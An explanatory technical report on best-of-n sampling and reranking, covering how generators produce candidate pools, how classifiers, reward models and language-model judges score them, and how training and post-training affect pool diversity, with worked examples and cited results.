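# Steering a language model by ranking its samples with a trained discriminator, and the limits of the method

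## Background: generating candidates and ranking them

Best-of-n sampling steers a language model without changing its weights. The language model, called the generator, produces n candidate texts for the same prompt, which form the candidate pool. A second model, the discriminator, scores each candidate for a wanted property, or attribute, such as positive sentiment or a correct answer. The system then returns the candidate with the highest score. Reranking is the wider term for any procedure that orders finished candidates by a score other than the probability the generator gave them.

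The method needs very little access to the generator. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that use a large model through an interface that returns only text, without weights or probabilities. The paper's example is a car manufacturer that wants to adapt a third-party in-car assistant to its users' feedback. Such a company cannot retrain the assistant, but it can send the same request sixteen times and keep the highest-scoring answer.

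### What the generator computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; training on a large body of text sets these probabilities. The chain rule of probability turns them into a probability for a whole text x with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

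The upright bar means "given". The prompt comes before the text, so every factor also depends on it. Suppose the prompt is "The hotel was", and the generator assigns "very" a probability of 0.08, then "quiet" 0.05, then a full stop 0.3. The continuation "very quiet." has probability 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0012, or about one draw in 830.

To sample a text, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, runs the generator again to get the probabilities for the next token, and repeats until the text ends. Two runs on the same prompt usually produce different texts, and over many runs a text with twice the probability of another appears about twice as often. Ranking depends on this randomness, because a generator that always took the most likely token would produce the same text n times.

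### What the discriminator adds

The discriminator assigns a number to a finished text. A sentiment classifier learns from labelled examples, and its number estimates p(a | x), the probability that text x has attribute a. A reward model instead learns from preferences between texts, and its scores have no natural zero or upper limit. This hardly matters for ranking, because only the order of the scores counts.

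The ideal would be to sample from p(x | a): texts as the generator would produce them, restricted to those with the attribute. Bayes' rule gives that distribution in terms of the two models already at hand:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a), or, for short, p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The factor p(x) comes from the generator and favours texts that read like ordinary language. The factor p(a | x) comes from the discriminator and favours texts with the attribute. The divisor p(a) is the base rate, the probability that a single unselected sample has the attribute. It is the same for every text, so it does not affect how texts compare, and the sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that it has been left out.

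Both factors are necessary. The word "wonderful" repeated forty times may get a very high sentiment score, but the generator would almost never produce it. A bus timetable can be probable text and express no sentiment.

Computing p(x | a) exactly would require summing the product p(x) p(a | x) over every possible text, which is infeasible because there are astronomically many. A text of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. Sampling a pool of candidates avoids the sum. Sampling already accounts for p(x), because the generator produces more probable texts more often, so the discriminator only has to estimate p(a | x) for the few texts in the pool.

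### The procedure, with an example

Best-of-n has four steps:

1. Draw n texts from the generator for the same prompt.
2. Score each text with the discriminator.
3. Sort the texts by score.
4. Return the text at the top.

In this example, the prompt is "The hotel was" and the target is positive sentiment. The generator can produce only three continuations, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Continuation | p(x) | Score p(a \| x) | Product | p(x \| a) |
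|---|---|---|---|---|
| "five minutes from the station." | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 55% |
| "so noisy that we left a day early." | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 3% |
| "lovely, and the staff remembered our names." | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 42% |

If three draws give each continuation once, the sort puts the lovely hotel first, the station second and the noisy hotel last, and the procedure returns the lovely hotel. The products in the fourth column add up to the base rate, 0.455, and dividing each product by the base rate gives the last column.

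Best-of-n does not reproduce that last column. It returns the lovely hotel whenever at least one draw produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, for three draws and 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%, for twenty. Best-of-n is therefore close to the target distribution when the pool is small, but as the pool grows, it favours the highest-scoring samples more than the target does. Rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with a probability equal to its score and otherwise draws again, would match the column exactly. Most systems still use the top score because it is simple and the number of draws is known beforehand.

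The code is short. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling*, a documentation page for a widely used training library, wraps the four steps in one class, with a sentiment classifier as the example scorer and a default pool of four. (The library deprecated the class in version 0.24.)

### Where the method came from

The idea predates large language models and comes from machine translation. Under the noisy-channel view, a translator from Chinese into English treats the Chinese sentence as a garbled version of an English one and looks for the most probable original. If e is the English sentence and f the foreign one, the translator chooses the e that maximises p(e) · p(f | e), which is the formula above with different letters. Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, note that this model had by then been the foundation of statistical translation for more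 than ten years.

In reranking, a baseline system first listed its best candidate translations, and a separate scorer then reordered them. The scorer could use features of the whole sentence that the baseline could not handle. In the 2003 work that Shen and colleagues built on, a team reranked 1,000 candidates per sentence and raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 31.6 to 32.9, a small gain for so many candidates. The team tried about 450 features, but the score stopped improving after about a dozen.

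Neural models made reranking more effective. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) reranked German-to-English candidates with a language model for p(e) and a reverse translation model for p(f | e), alongside the ordinary forward model. With 100 candidates, the forward model alone reached 39.2 BLEU. Adding only the language model raised this to 40.7, adding only the reverse model raised it to 40.5, and adding both raised it to 43.2. The joint gain of 4.0 points is larger than the two separate gains combined, which is decent evidence that both factors in Bayes' rule matter in practice. The full combination also gained 2.4 points as the list grew from 5 candidates to 100, while the forward model alone gained almost nothing.

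These lists differ from a modern candidate pool in one respect: a search for likely translations produced them, where best-of-n draws at random.

In the same year, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied the equation from translation to attributes such as topic and sentiment. The generator was GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, and the sentiment discriminator was a single layer with roughly a thousand. The paper's main method adjusts the generator's internal activations while it produces the text. The paper also ranks finished samples, both as an addition to this method and on its own as a baseline. Ranking alone helped more with sentiment than with topic. Human annotators found 11.1% of single samples to be on the requested topic, against 15.8% after ranking, while the share with the requested sentiment rose from 19.3% to 41.5%.

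Dathathri and colleagues attribute the better sentiment result to how often the generator produces the right sentiment unaided. It writes negative sentences fairly often, for example, so a pool is likely to contain one. The results from their combined system fit this explanation. The adjusted activations made the right sentiment more common in the pool, and ranking then raised accuracy from 39.6% to 73.7%, a larger gain than it had produced with the unmodified generator.

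From 2020, reward models became the usual scorers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected human judgements on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a model to predict which summary people would prefer. They used this reward model mainly to train the generator, but they also ran best-of-n with several scorers and asked people to judge the selected summaries. This allows a direct comparison of scorers because nothing else in the pipeline changes. Selecting by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner, and at a substantially lower level of human preference, than selecting by the reward models.

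### Where people use it now

The most visible use is choosing among answers at run time. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed 82% of a set of 500 real software bugs. According to R&D World, Anthropic got that figure by making several parallel attempts at each bug, discarding the patches that broke visible tests, and letting an internal scoring model choose among the rest. Such a score measures the generator and the discriminator together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write that the method is practical because it is simple, requires no extra training and works on top of almost any model, including one that has already had preference training.

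Developers also select samples to build training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model generates several solutions to each problem, a check discards the bad ones, and the developers train on the rest. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call this a standard method for training agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. For coding agents the check is often a test suite, so no learned discriminator is needed. Where there is no exact check, a model has to score the samples. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, a 2026 paper on recommender systems, a teacher model produces several explanations of a user's next choice, and each is scored by how much it helps a second model predict that choice. The best explanation enters the training set only if it improves the prediction.

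The candidates can also be actions. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), an agent in a physical or simulated environment samples several possible next actions. A fine-tuned discriminator gives each action a yes-or-no verdict several times, and the agent carries out the action with the highest average. *DiVeR* (2026) applies the same scheme to short sequences of robot movements. Designers of such systems have to decide how much to generate before selecting. One baseline in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) picks the best of three candidates at every step, while another picks the best of three complete runs of the task. Choosing at every step can stop a mistake before later steps build on it, but the discriminator then has to judge an action before its consequences are known.

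### What decides whether it works

In all these settings, the result depends on whether the pool contains a good text, whether the discriminator identifies it, and what is lost by selecting.

When success on a task can be checked exactly, researchers can measure the pool and the discriminator separately. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the discriminator to choose among five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line jobs. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the discriminator's choice succeeded 86.5% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. All five attempts failed on the other 7.9% of tasks, so no discriminator could have helped there. The 5.6-point gap between the discriminator and a perfect selector came from the discriminator's own errors. On SWE-bench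 Verified, the same kind of bug-fixing test as Anthropic's, Kwok and colleagues pooled one attempt from each of three different models. The average attempt succeeded 76.1% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. The discriminator reached 78.2%, a quarter of the available gain.

Drawing more candidates improves the odds that the pool contains a good one, but it also gives the discriminator more chances to be wrong. On grade-school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the score of the selected answer kept rising with the number of candidates, n, while the share of correct answers could peak and then fall. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on both models, best-of-n with a properly tuned n is optimal for win rate, a measure based on pairwise comparisons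 of outputs.

Selection wastes computation, because it discards n − 1 of every n texts generated. It also reduces variety. The imaginary hotel generator had three possible outputs, and with a pool of twenty, its users would see the one about the lovely staff 99 times in 100.

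## The generator: training by next-word prediction and drawing the pool

A generator's training decides how often the wanted attribute turns up in the pool and how much the candidates differ from one another.

### The training objective

During training, the model reads a text from the data and assigns a probability to each token that actually came next. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

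L(x) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁) = −log p(x)

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot. In natural logarithms, the earlier continuation "very quiet." has a loss of 2.53 for "very", 3.00 for "quiet" and 1.20 for the full stop, or 6.73 in total. Training changes the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the dataset. This is usually called cross-entropy training, or maximum-likelihood training because the lowest loss gives the data the highest probability.

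Dialogue models use a variant. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of Google chat models with up to 137 billion parameters. The team first trained them with the ordinary loss on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. It then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller and more specific dataset. Each fine-tuning example had a context c, such as "What's up?", and a response y, such as "not much.", and only the response counted towards the loss:

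L(y | c) = −log p(y₁ | c) − log p(y₂ | c, y₁) − …

The model still reads the context, but training no longer pushes it to predict what users write.

### Why the objective has no preference for the attribute

Neither formula contains a term for sentiment, safety or correctness. Suppose that 30% of the continuations of "The hotel was" in the training data are complaints, and that the model gives complaints a total probability of q. The part of the average loss that depends on q is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q). This is 0.76 at q = 0.1 and reaches its minimum, 0.61, at q = 0.3. A model that generates complaints less often than they appear in the data therefore has a higher loss, so training moves the base rate towards their share in the data.

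With ordinary training alone, larger LaMDA models wrote more sensible and specific responses, but their safety ratings barely improved between 2 billion and 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this because the training text contained both safe and unsafe examples, and the model learns to match that mixture. A larger model matches it more accurately, so developers have to change the data or the objective to make safe responses more common. The LaMDA team changed the data by also fine-tuning on dialogue that its discriminators had filtered.

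### Training against a discriminator

Another option is to build a discriminator into the training itself. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the discriminator D estimates the probability that a text is real and not machine-made. The two models then train against each other:

min over G, max over D: E_real[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E_real is an average over real texts and E_G is an average over the generator's texts. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of text apart, and the generator learns to produce texts that the discriminator classifies as real. Researchers hoped this would fix exposure bias, the mismatch between likelihood training, where the model always continues human text, and generation, where it has to continue its own.

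GANs are hard to train on text because choosing a token is a discrete step, and the discriminator's gradient cannot pass back through it to the generator. Many text GANs instead used reinforcement learning, which samples texts and raises the probability of those that score well.

In the late 2010s, many papers reported that GANs wrote better sentences than likelihood-trained models. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) that these comparisons had left out variety. They used the temperature α, which changes each token probability p to p^(1/α) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities.

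One standard test used artificial data generated by a small fixed network, so researchers could calculate exactly how probable each sample was under the true source. A lower score means more probable samples. Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, worse than all four, but 5.50 at temperature 0.4. Its best score was 4.58 at temperature 0.001, where it repeats one sequence.

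Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. On news sentences, they measured quality by BLEU overlap with real news, and variety by self-BLEU, the overlap of the samples with each other. They also measured quality by scoring the samples with a language model trained on real text, and variety by scoring real text with a language model trained on the samples. The likelihood-trained model beat every GAN at every level of variety on the news data, although the team had tried 300 configurations of its own GAN and only a sixth as many of the likelihood model. In one comparison in the appendix of *Language GANs Falling Short*, the likelihood model and a system called LeakGAN both had a BLEU of 0.21, but the likelihood model's samples were more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.38 against LeakGAN's 0.51.

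The GAN's outputs became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began, so much of the apparent gain in quality was the kind that lowering the temperature also gives. The best GANs were those that had moved least from their likelihood-trained starting point. These models were small by today's standards, and Caccia and colleagues found BLEU a poor guide to whether a sentence made sense. *Training language GANs from Scratch*, a follow-up from the next year, narrowed the gap. Its GAN scored slightly better than likelihood training on one combined measure, but its outputs appeared less varied on another.

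Caccia and colleagues also tried leaving the generator unchanged and using a discriminator to reject finished samples, which is close to the method of this report. Rejecting samples this way did not improve the trade-off between quality and variety, probably because their discriminator judged whether text looked real, which p(x) already covers. A sentiment classifier adds information that the generator's loss never used.

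### Sampling settings

Temperature is one of three common settings for drawing the pool. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when probability is spread across more tokens. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. The table applies each setting to an invented set of next words after "The hotel was". Its last row gives the chance that at least one of 16 candidates starts with "lovely".

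| Next word | Unchanged | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 40% | 56% | 30% | 47% | 42% |
| quiet | 30% | 32% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| noisy | 15% | 8% | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| lovely | 10% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 11% |
| haunted | 5% | 1% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely" in a pool of 16 | 81% | 44% | 93% | 0% | 83% |

A low temperature makes "lovely" rare, while top-k with k = 3 removes it, so no discriminator can select it. In practice k is much larger. The LaMDA team, for example, used k = 40 to draw 16 candidates from its pre-trained model. High temperatures can make text incoherent because they raise the chance of an unlikely word at every token. In the samples that Caccia and colleagues print, grammar breaks down at temperature 2, while at 0.7 the sentences read well and still vary.

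The best temperature depends on the size of the pool and on the discriminator. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. When they picked the answer with an exact check, the best temperature rose with the size of the pool. When they used a learned discriminator, lower temperatures generally worked better, because high ones produced more bad answers that the discriminator could pick by mistake.

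### Near-duplicates and the effective pool

A pool is less likely to contain a candidate with the desired attribute if most of its candidates are rewordings of the same answer. Suppose 13 of 16 candidates reword one answer, and the other three differ from it and from each other, so the pool holds four distinct answers. If each distinct answer has the attribute with probability 0.2, independently of the rest, the chance that the pool contains a success is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Sixteen distinct answers would take the same number of generations and raise that chance to 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%.

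The Vendi score is a common way to measure this. It estimates the effective number of different texts in a set from how similar they are, and runs from 1, when all are identical, to n, the number of texts, when none resemble each other. If rewordings count as identical and the other answers as completely different, the example pool scores 2.0. The pool contains four distinct answers, but the score is lower because it gives less weight to rare ones. For ranking, this somewhat understates the pool's variety, since a good candidate only has to appear once.

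### How post-training narrows the pool

Most generators in use have gone through post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how this affects the diversity of a pool of 16 samples. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after every stage, and compared 13 versions on 15 tasks at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it fell to 1.3.

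The stage at which variety disappeared depended on the training data. In one version, training on reasoning examples written by only two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. A version with more varied sources had lost 38% by the same point, and preference training then removed another 23% of the original amount. The two versions ended up almost equally narrow. Variety in wording did not fall with variety in meaning. On story prompts, a measure related to the distinct-n score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the two-teacher version, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different word sequences would therefore not have revealed the loss of variety in meaning.

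Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but less than 10% remained on one set of coding problems.

On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of the problems with a single answer, and the two-teacher version solved 93%. Yet for every model, a pool of 16 answers contained a correct one on 94–97% of problems. A perfect discriminator would therefore raise the base model's score by about forty points but the two-teacher version's by at most four, since post-training had already provided most of the gain available from selection.

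Larger models have this problem too. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the trend reversed among the instruction-tuned versions. Asking for variety in the prompt helped but did not close the gap. Springer and colleagues think this is because larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely, and in their own training runs, more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. Human taste may also contribute. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss of variety to annotators' preference for familiar text.

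As a remedy, Springer and colleagues propose starting each pre-training document with a short description of its topic and content. During fine-tuning, the description stays in the examples but does not count towards the loss, which is the same device the dialogue loss uses. This lets the model keep its broad range of topics while it learns how to respond. Models trained this way lost up to six times less variety than ordinary fine-tuned ones. The method requires control over pre-training, which few users of a generator have.

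### Training the generator to be sampled n times

Ordinary training aims at one good answer, even when the system will draw many. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) contrasts the usual objective, the expected score of one response, E[r(y)], with the expected maximum that best-of-n depends on, E[max(r(y₁), …, r(y_n))]. When answers are simply right or wrong, the expected maximum equals pass@n, the probability that at least one of n samples is correct. Best-of-n would reach this value with a perfect discriminator.

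Further training can improve a model's single answers while making a pool of its samples less likely to contain a correct one. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 12,000 MATH problems with the ordinary loss and tested it on 500 others. Between the first and fourth pass through the data, single-answer accuracy rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 samples, fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model had become too confident, often in wrong answers, and repeated them across its samples.

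A toy case from the same paper shows how both can happen at once. One model always answers one problem correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to another, so it scores 50% however many samples it draws. A second model has a 0.1 probability of answering each problem correctly. It scores 10% with one sample, but with seven it scores 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, and overtakes the first model.

Chen and colleagues replaced the loss −log p, where p is the model's probability of the correct answer, with the negative logarithm of the chance that n samples include it:

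L_n = −log(1 − (1 − p)^n)

At n = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For larger n, it shrinks the update on problems the model already solves often enough, which shifts training toward problems that a pool of n samples would still miss. With n = 16, an example at p = 0.01 keeps 93% of its ordinary update, while one at p = 0.5 keeps about 0.02%.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, applied this loss to Mistral 7B, another small model, on the same benchmark:

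| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 15.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| n = 4 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| n = 16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| n = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

Each model did best at the pool size it was trained for, but this training slightly lowered its accuracy on single answers. The standard errors are about two points, so the gains at 64 samples are convincing, but the differences at 4 could be noise.

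When scores are graded, the formula can't use the probability of a single correct answer, so Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply each sample's update by n · F^(n−1), where F is the share of samples with a lower score. For n = 8, a sample in the middle of the ranking gets a weight of 0.06, and one that scores higher than 95% of the others gets 5.6. They tested this on a model that generates protein sequences. In the harder of two tasks, training for best-of-4 lowered the average score of a single sample from 7.26 to 5.82 but raised the best score among 32 samples from 8.89 to 9.94.

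As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the system draws n samples at run time, so only one of them has to be good and the others can vary. This differs from training a model to imitate best-of-n in a single draw.

These experiments relied on exact checks or a known scoring formula. Chow and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B with a learned discriminator. The model produced 32 answers, the discriminator chose one, and training rewarded the model if that answer was correct. Best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%, so training with a larger pool does not always reduce single-answer accuracy. A version trained with the exact check instead raised pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32, from 60.0% to 67.0%, but it gained much less when the learned discriminator made the final choice. The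 generator did best when it was trained with the same discriminator that later selected its answers. Before this training, the discriminator missed more than half of the problems it could have gotten right, choosing a correct answer on 26.8% of problems when one was available on 60.0%.

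## The discriminator: training data, objectives and scores

How well a discriminator ranks samples depends on the texts and the loss used to train it. Common designs are a linear layer on the generator's own representations, a separately fine-tuned classifier, a reward model, and a language model prompted as a judge.

### A linear layer on the generator's representations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, for each token in a text. The discriminator that needs the least compute averages these lists over the whole text. For each class, such as "positive" or "negative", it then multiplies every number in the average by a learned weight and adds up the results. Finally, a softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

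Dathathri and colleagues built their sentiment discriminator by training a linear layer on the generator's hidden states. They used sentences from film reviews, labelled from very negative to very positive. Training takes little compute because the generator's weights stay fixed, but the layer can only use information that a weighted sum of the hidden-state values can extract.

The discriminator's accuracy also depends on which layer of the generator supplies its input. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, attached linear layers to Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take both images and text as input. In the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 5.8 points higher with representations from six layers before the last than with those from the last layer.

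### A separately fine-tuned classifier

Here training changes all the weights of a second model, often one much smaller than the generator. Each example has a label y, which is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The classifier returns a score s between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss is

L = −y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s)

A hard label is exactly 0 or 1, while a soft label can lie anywhere in between. If seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic, its soft label is 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the score s is 0.7. A majority vote would round the label up to 1, so training would push the score as high as it would for a comment that all ten found toxic. Soft labels therefore help a classifier rank clear cases above borderline ones, but they require several annotators per text.

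The score estimates p(a | x). If it is calibrated, about 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 have the attribute. The calibration holds only for the mix of texts in the training data. Suppose half the training texts had the attribute, but only 5% of the generator's samples do. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in the training data. The lower base rate multiplies those odds by 1/19, which leaves a probability of about 17%. The correction lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking.

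### A reward model trained on preferences

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. People, other models or automatic checks can make the choice. The usual objective is the Bradley–Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use. It gives each response a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

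P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual choice:

L = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

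The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes nothing. A response that scores 3 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. This doesn't affect best-of-n, but it matters when developers keep, say, the top 30% of responses across all prompts as training data. *Poolwise* (2026) tested corrections based on a reference score for each prompt and found no clear improvement over the raw scores.

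Calibration of a reward model usually concerns the margin d between the scores of two responses. To measure calibration, *WildReward* (2026) fits two constants, a and b, on half of a set of test pairs, so that 1 / (1 + e^−(a·d + b)) gives the probability that the higher-scoring response is better. It then measures how far these probabilities are from the actual success rates on the other half.

The choice of training pairs determines what the scores measure. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two public preference collections, Tulu and Skywork. The Tulu version was better at recognising factual errors (75% against 63%), and the Skywork version was better at recognising off-topic answers (92% against 76%). A version trained on both collections scored 74% on factual errors and 91% on off-topic answers.

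Training pairs can be made without annotators. Li and colleagues trained their linear layers with the Bradley–Terry loss on image captions from the web. They treated the original caption as chosen and a copy with one altered fact, such as a blue fence instead of a red one, as rejected. When they instead paired human captions with a model's captions of the same images, the discriminator scored 36% on a benchmark where chance is 50%, and in every best-of-n test it picked captions with more invented objects. Human and machine captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and a discriminator trained on such pairs learns all three differences.

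### A language model as judge

A language model used as a judge needs no labelled data, only a prompt that describes what to look for. It can rate each text, for example from 1 to 10, or compare texts directly. It is not trained to make its ratings match a probability or a preference rate, so what a rating means depends on the model and the prompt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to each problem. On competition mathematics, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 86% of the time with one standard judging prompt and 63% with another.

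Judges also often give several responses the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to rate chat responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 values, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain over random choice that it captured from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which makes both figures look better than they would in normal use.

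Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since n candidates make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for a pool of four and 496 for a pool of 32. Judges can also do worse on larger sets. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, accuracy dropped when the judge had to find one verified run among four to seven flawed ones instead of comparing two. Some of that drop comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly, which is at most 20% on the larger sets, compared with 50% on pairs.

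### Only the order within a pool counts

Multiplying all the scores in a pool by ten, or squaring a set of positive scores, does not change which candidate best-of-n returns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a discriminator that orders all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n, whatever scores it assigns. The same paper shows that such a discriminator can be less effective than a less accurate one for training the generator by reinforcement learning. Because only the order matters for selection, Sriraman and Block measure a discriminator's error by how often it misorders pairs rather than by the squared error of its scores.

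A discriminator can therefore be well calibrated and still select a poor candidate. In this invented example, four candidates answer the same prompt, and the second column gives the share of readers who would call each one positive.

| Candidate | Readers who call it positive | Calibrated score | Miscalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| B | 80% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| C | 60% | 0.70 | 0.06 |
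| D | 30% | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The calibrated scores are correct on average. The two candidates scored 0.70 average 70%, and the two scored 0.60 average 60%. But ranking by these scores never selects A. It chooses at random between B and C, which tie for the top score, and averages 70%, compared with 65% for a random choice from the whole pool. This 5-point gain is a fifth of the gain from always selecting A. The miscalibrated scores always select A, even though they are ten times too low.

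A discriminator can be calibrated across many prompts without being able to rank the candidates for any one prompt. For example, one that gives every candidate the average quality for its prompt is perfectly calibrated, but all the candidates for a given prompt tie, so it selects among them at random.

Landesberg found a milder version of this problem in a test with 5,000 prompts and four candidates for each. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Most of the variation, 81% in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's, was between prompts. The judge's ratings partly reflected which prompts had good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. The judge captured 21% of the possible gain and picked the best candidate 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.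 These candidates came from several models and system prompts, so the figures may differ when all candidates come from one generator.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the best-calibrated reward models also tended to score well on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' accuracy benchmark, though the correlation was imperfect.

### Training text and generated text

A discriminator usually learns from text that the generator did not produce. Dathathri and colleagues trained theirs on film reviews, then applied it to GPT-2's continuations of openings such as "The potato" and "The country". They checked the results with human annotators and a second classifier trained on a different set of film reviews. The table gives the share of samples with the requested sentiment.

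| Method | Human annotators | Film-review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Ranked samples | 41.5% | 62.2% |
| Adjusted activations and ranking | 73.7% | 78.8% |

Every text in the film-review data is labelled positive or negative. A continuation about a country's new chief minister may be neither, and the annotators could mark it that way. This probably explains much of the gap in the first row. It also means the classifier understated the benefit of ranking, which was 10 points by its labels and 22 by the annotators'.

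The gap was much larger for a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to write positive text. The classifier labeled 77.8% of its samples positive, but annotators judged only 13.3% positive when comparing them side by side with samples from Dathathri's system.

Discriminators can transfer well in other cases. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a linear layer on toxic online comments and used it to adjust GPT-2's activations. On prompts designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts, where toxic outputs were rarer, the effect was inconsistent.

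The source of the mistakes in the training or test data also matters. Malik and colleagues collected factual errors that models made unprompted and subtle ones that models were instructed to insert. Reward models detected the unprompted errors less reliably, and these are the errors a real pool contains. Malik and colleagues also compared responses from eight models to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favoured text from the model they had been trained from. This bias could affect the ranking only when a pool mixes samples from several generators.

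### Errors at the top of the ranking

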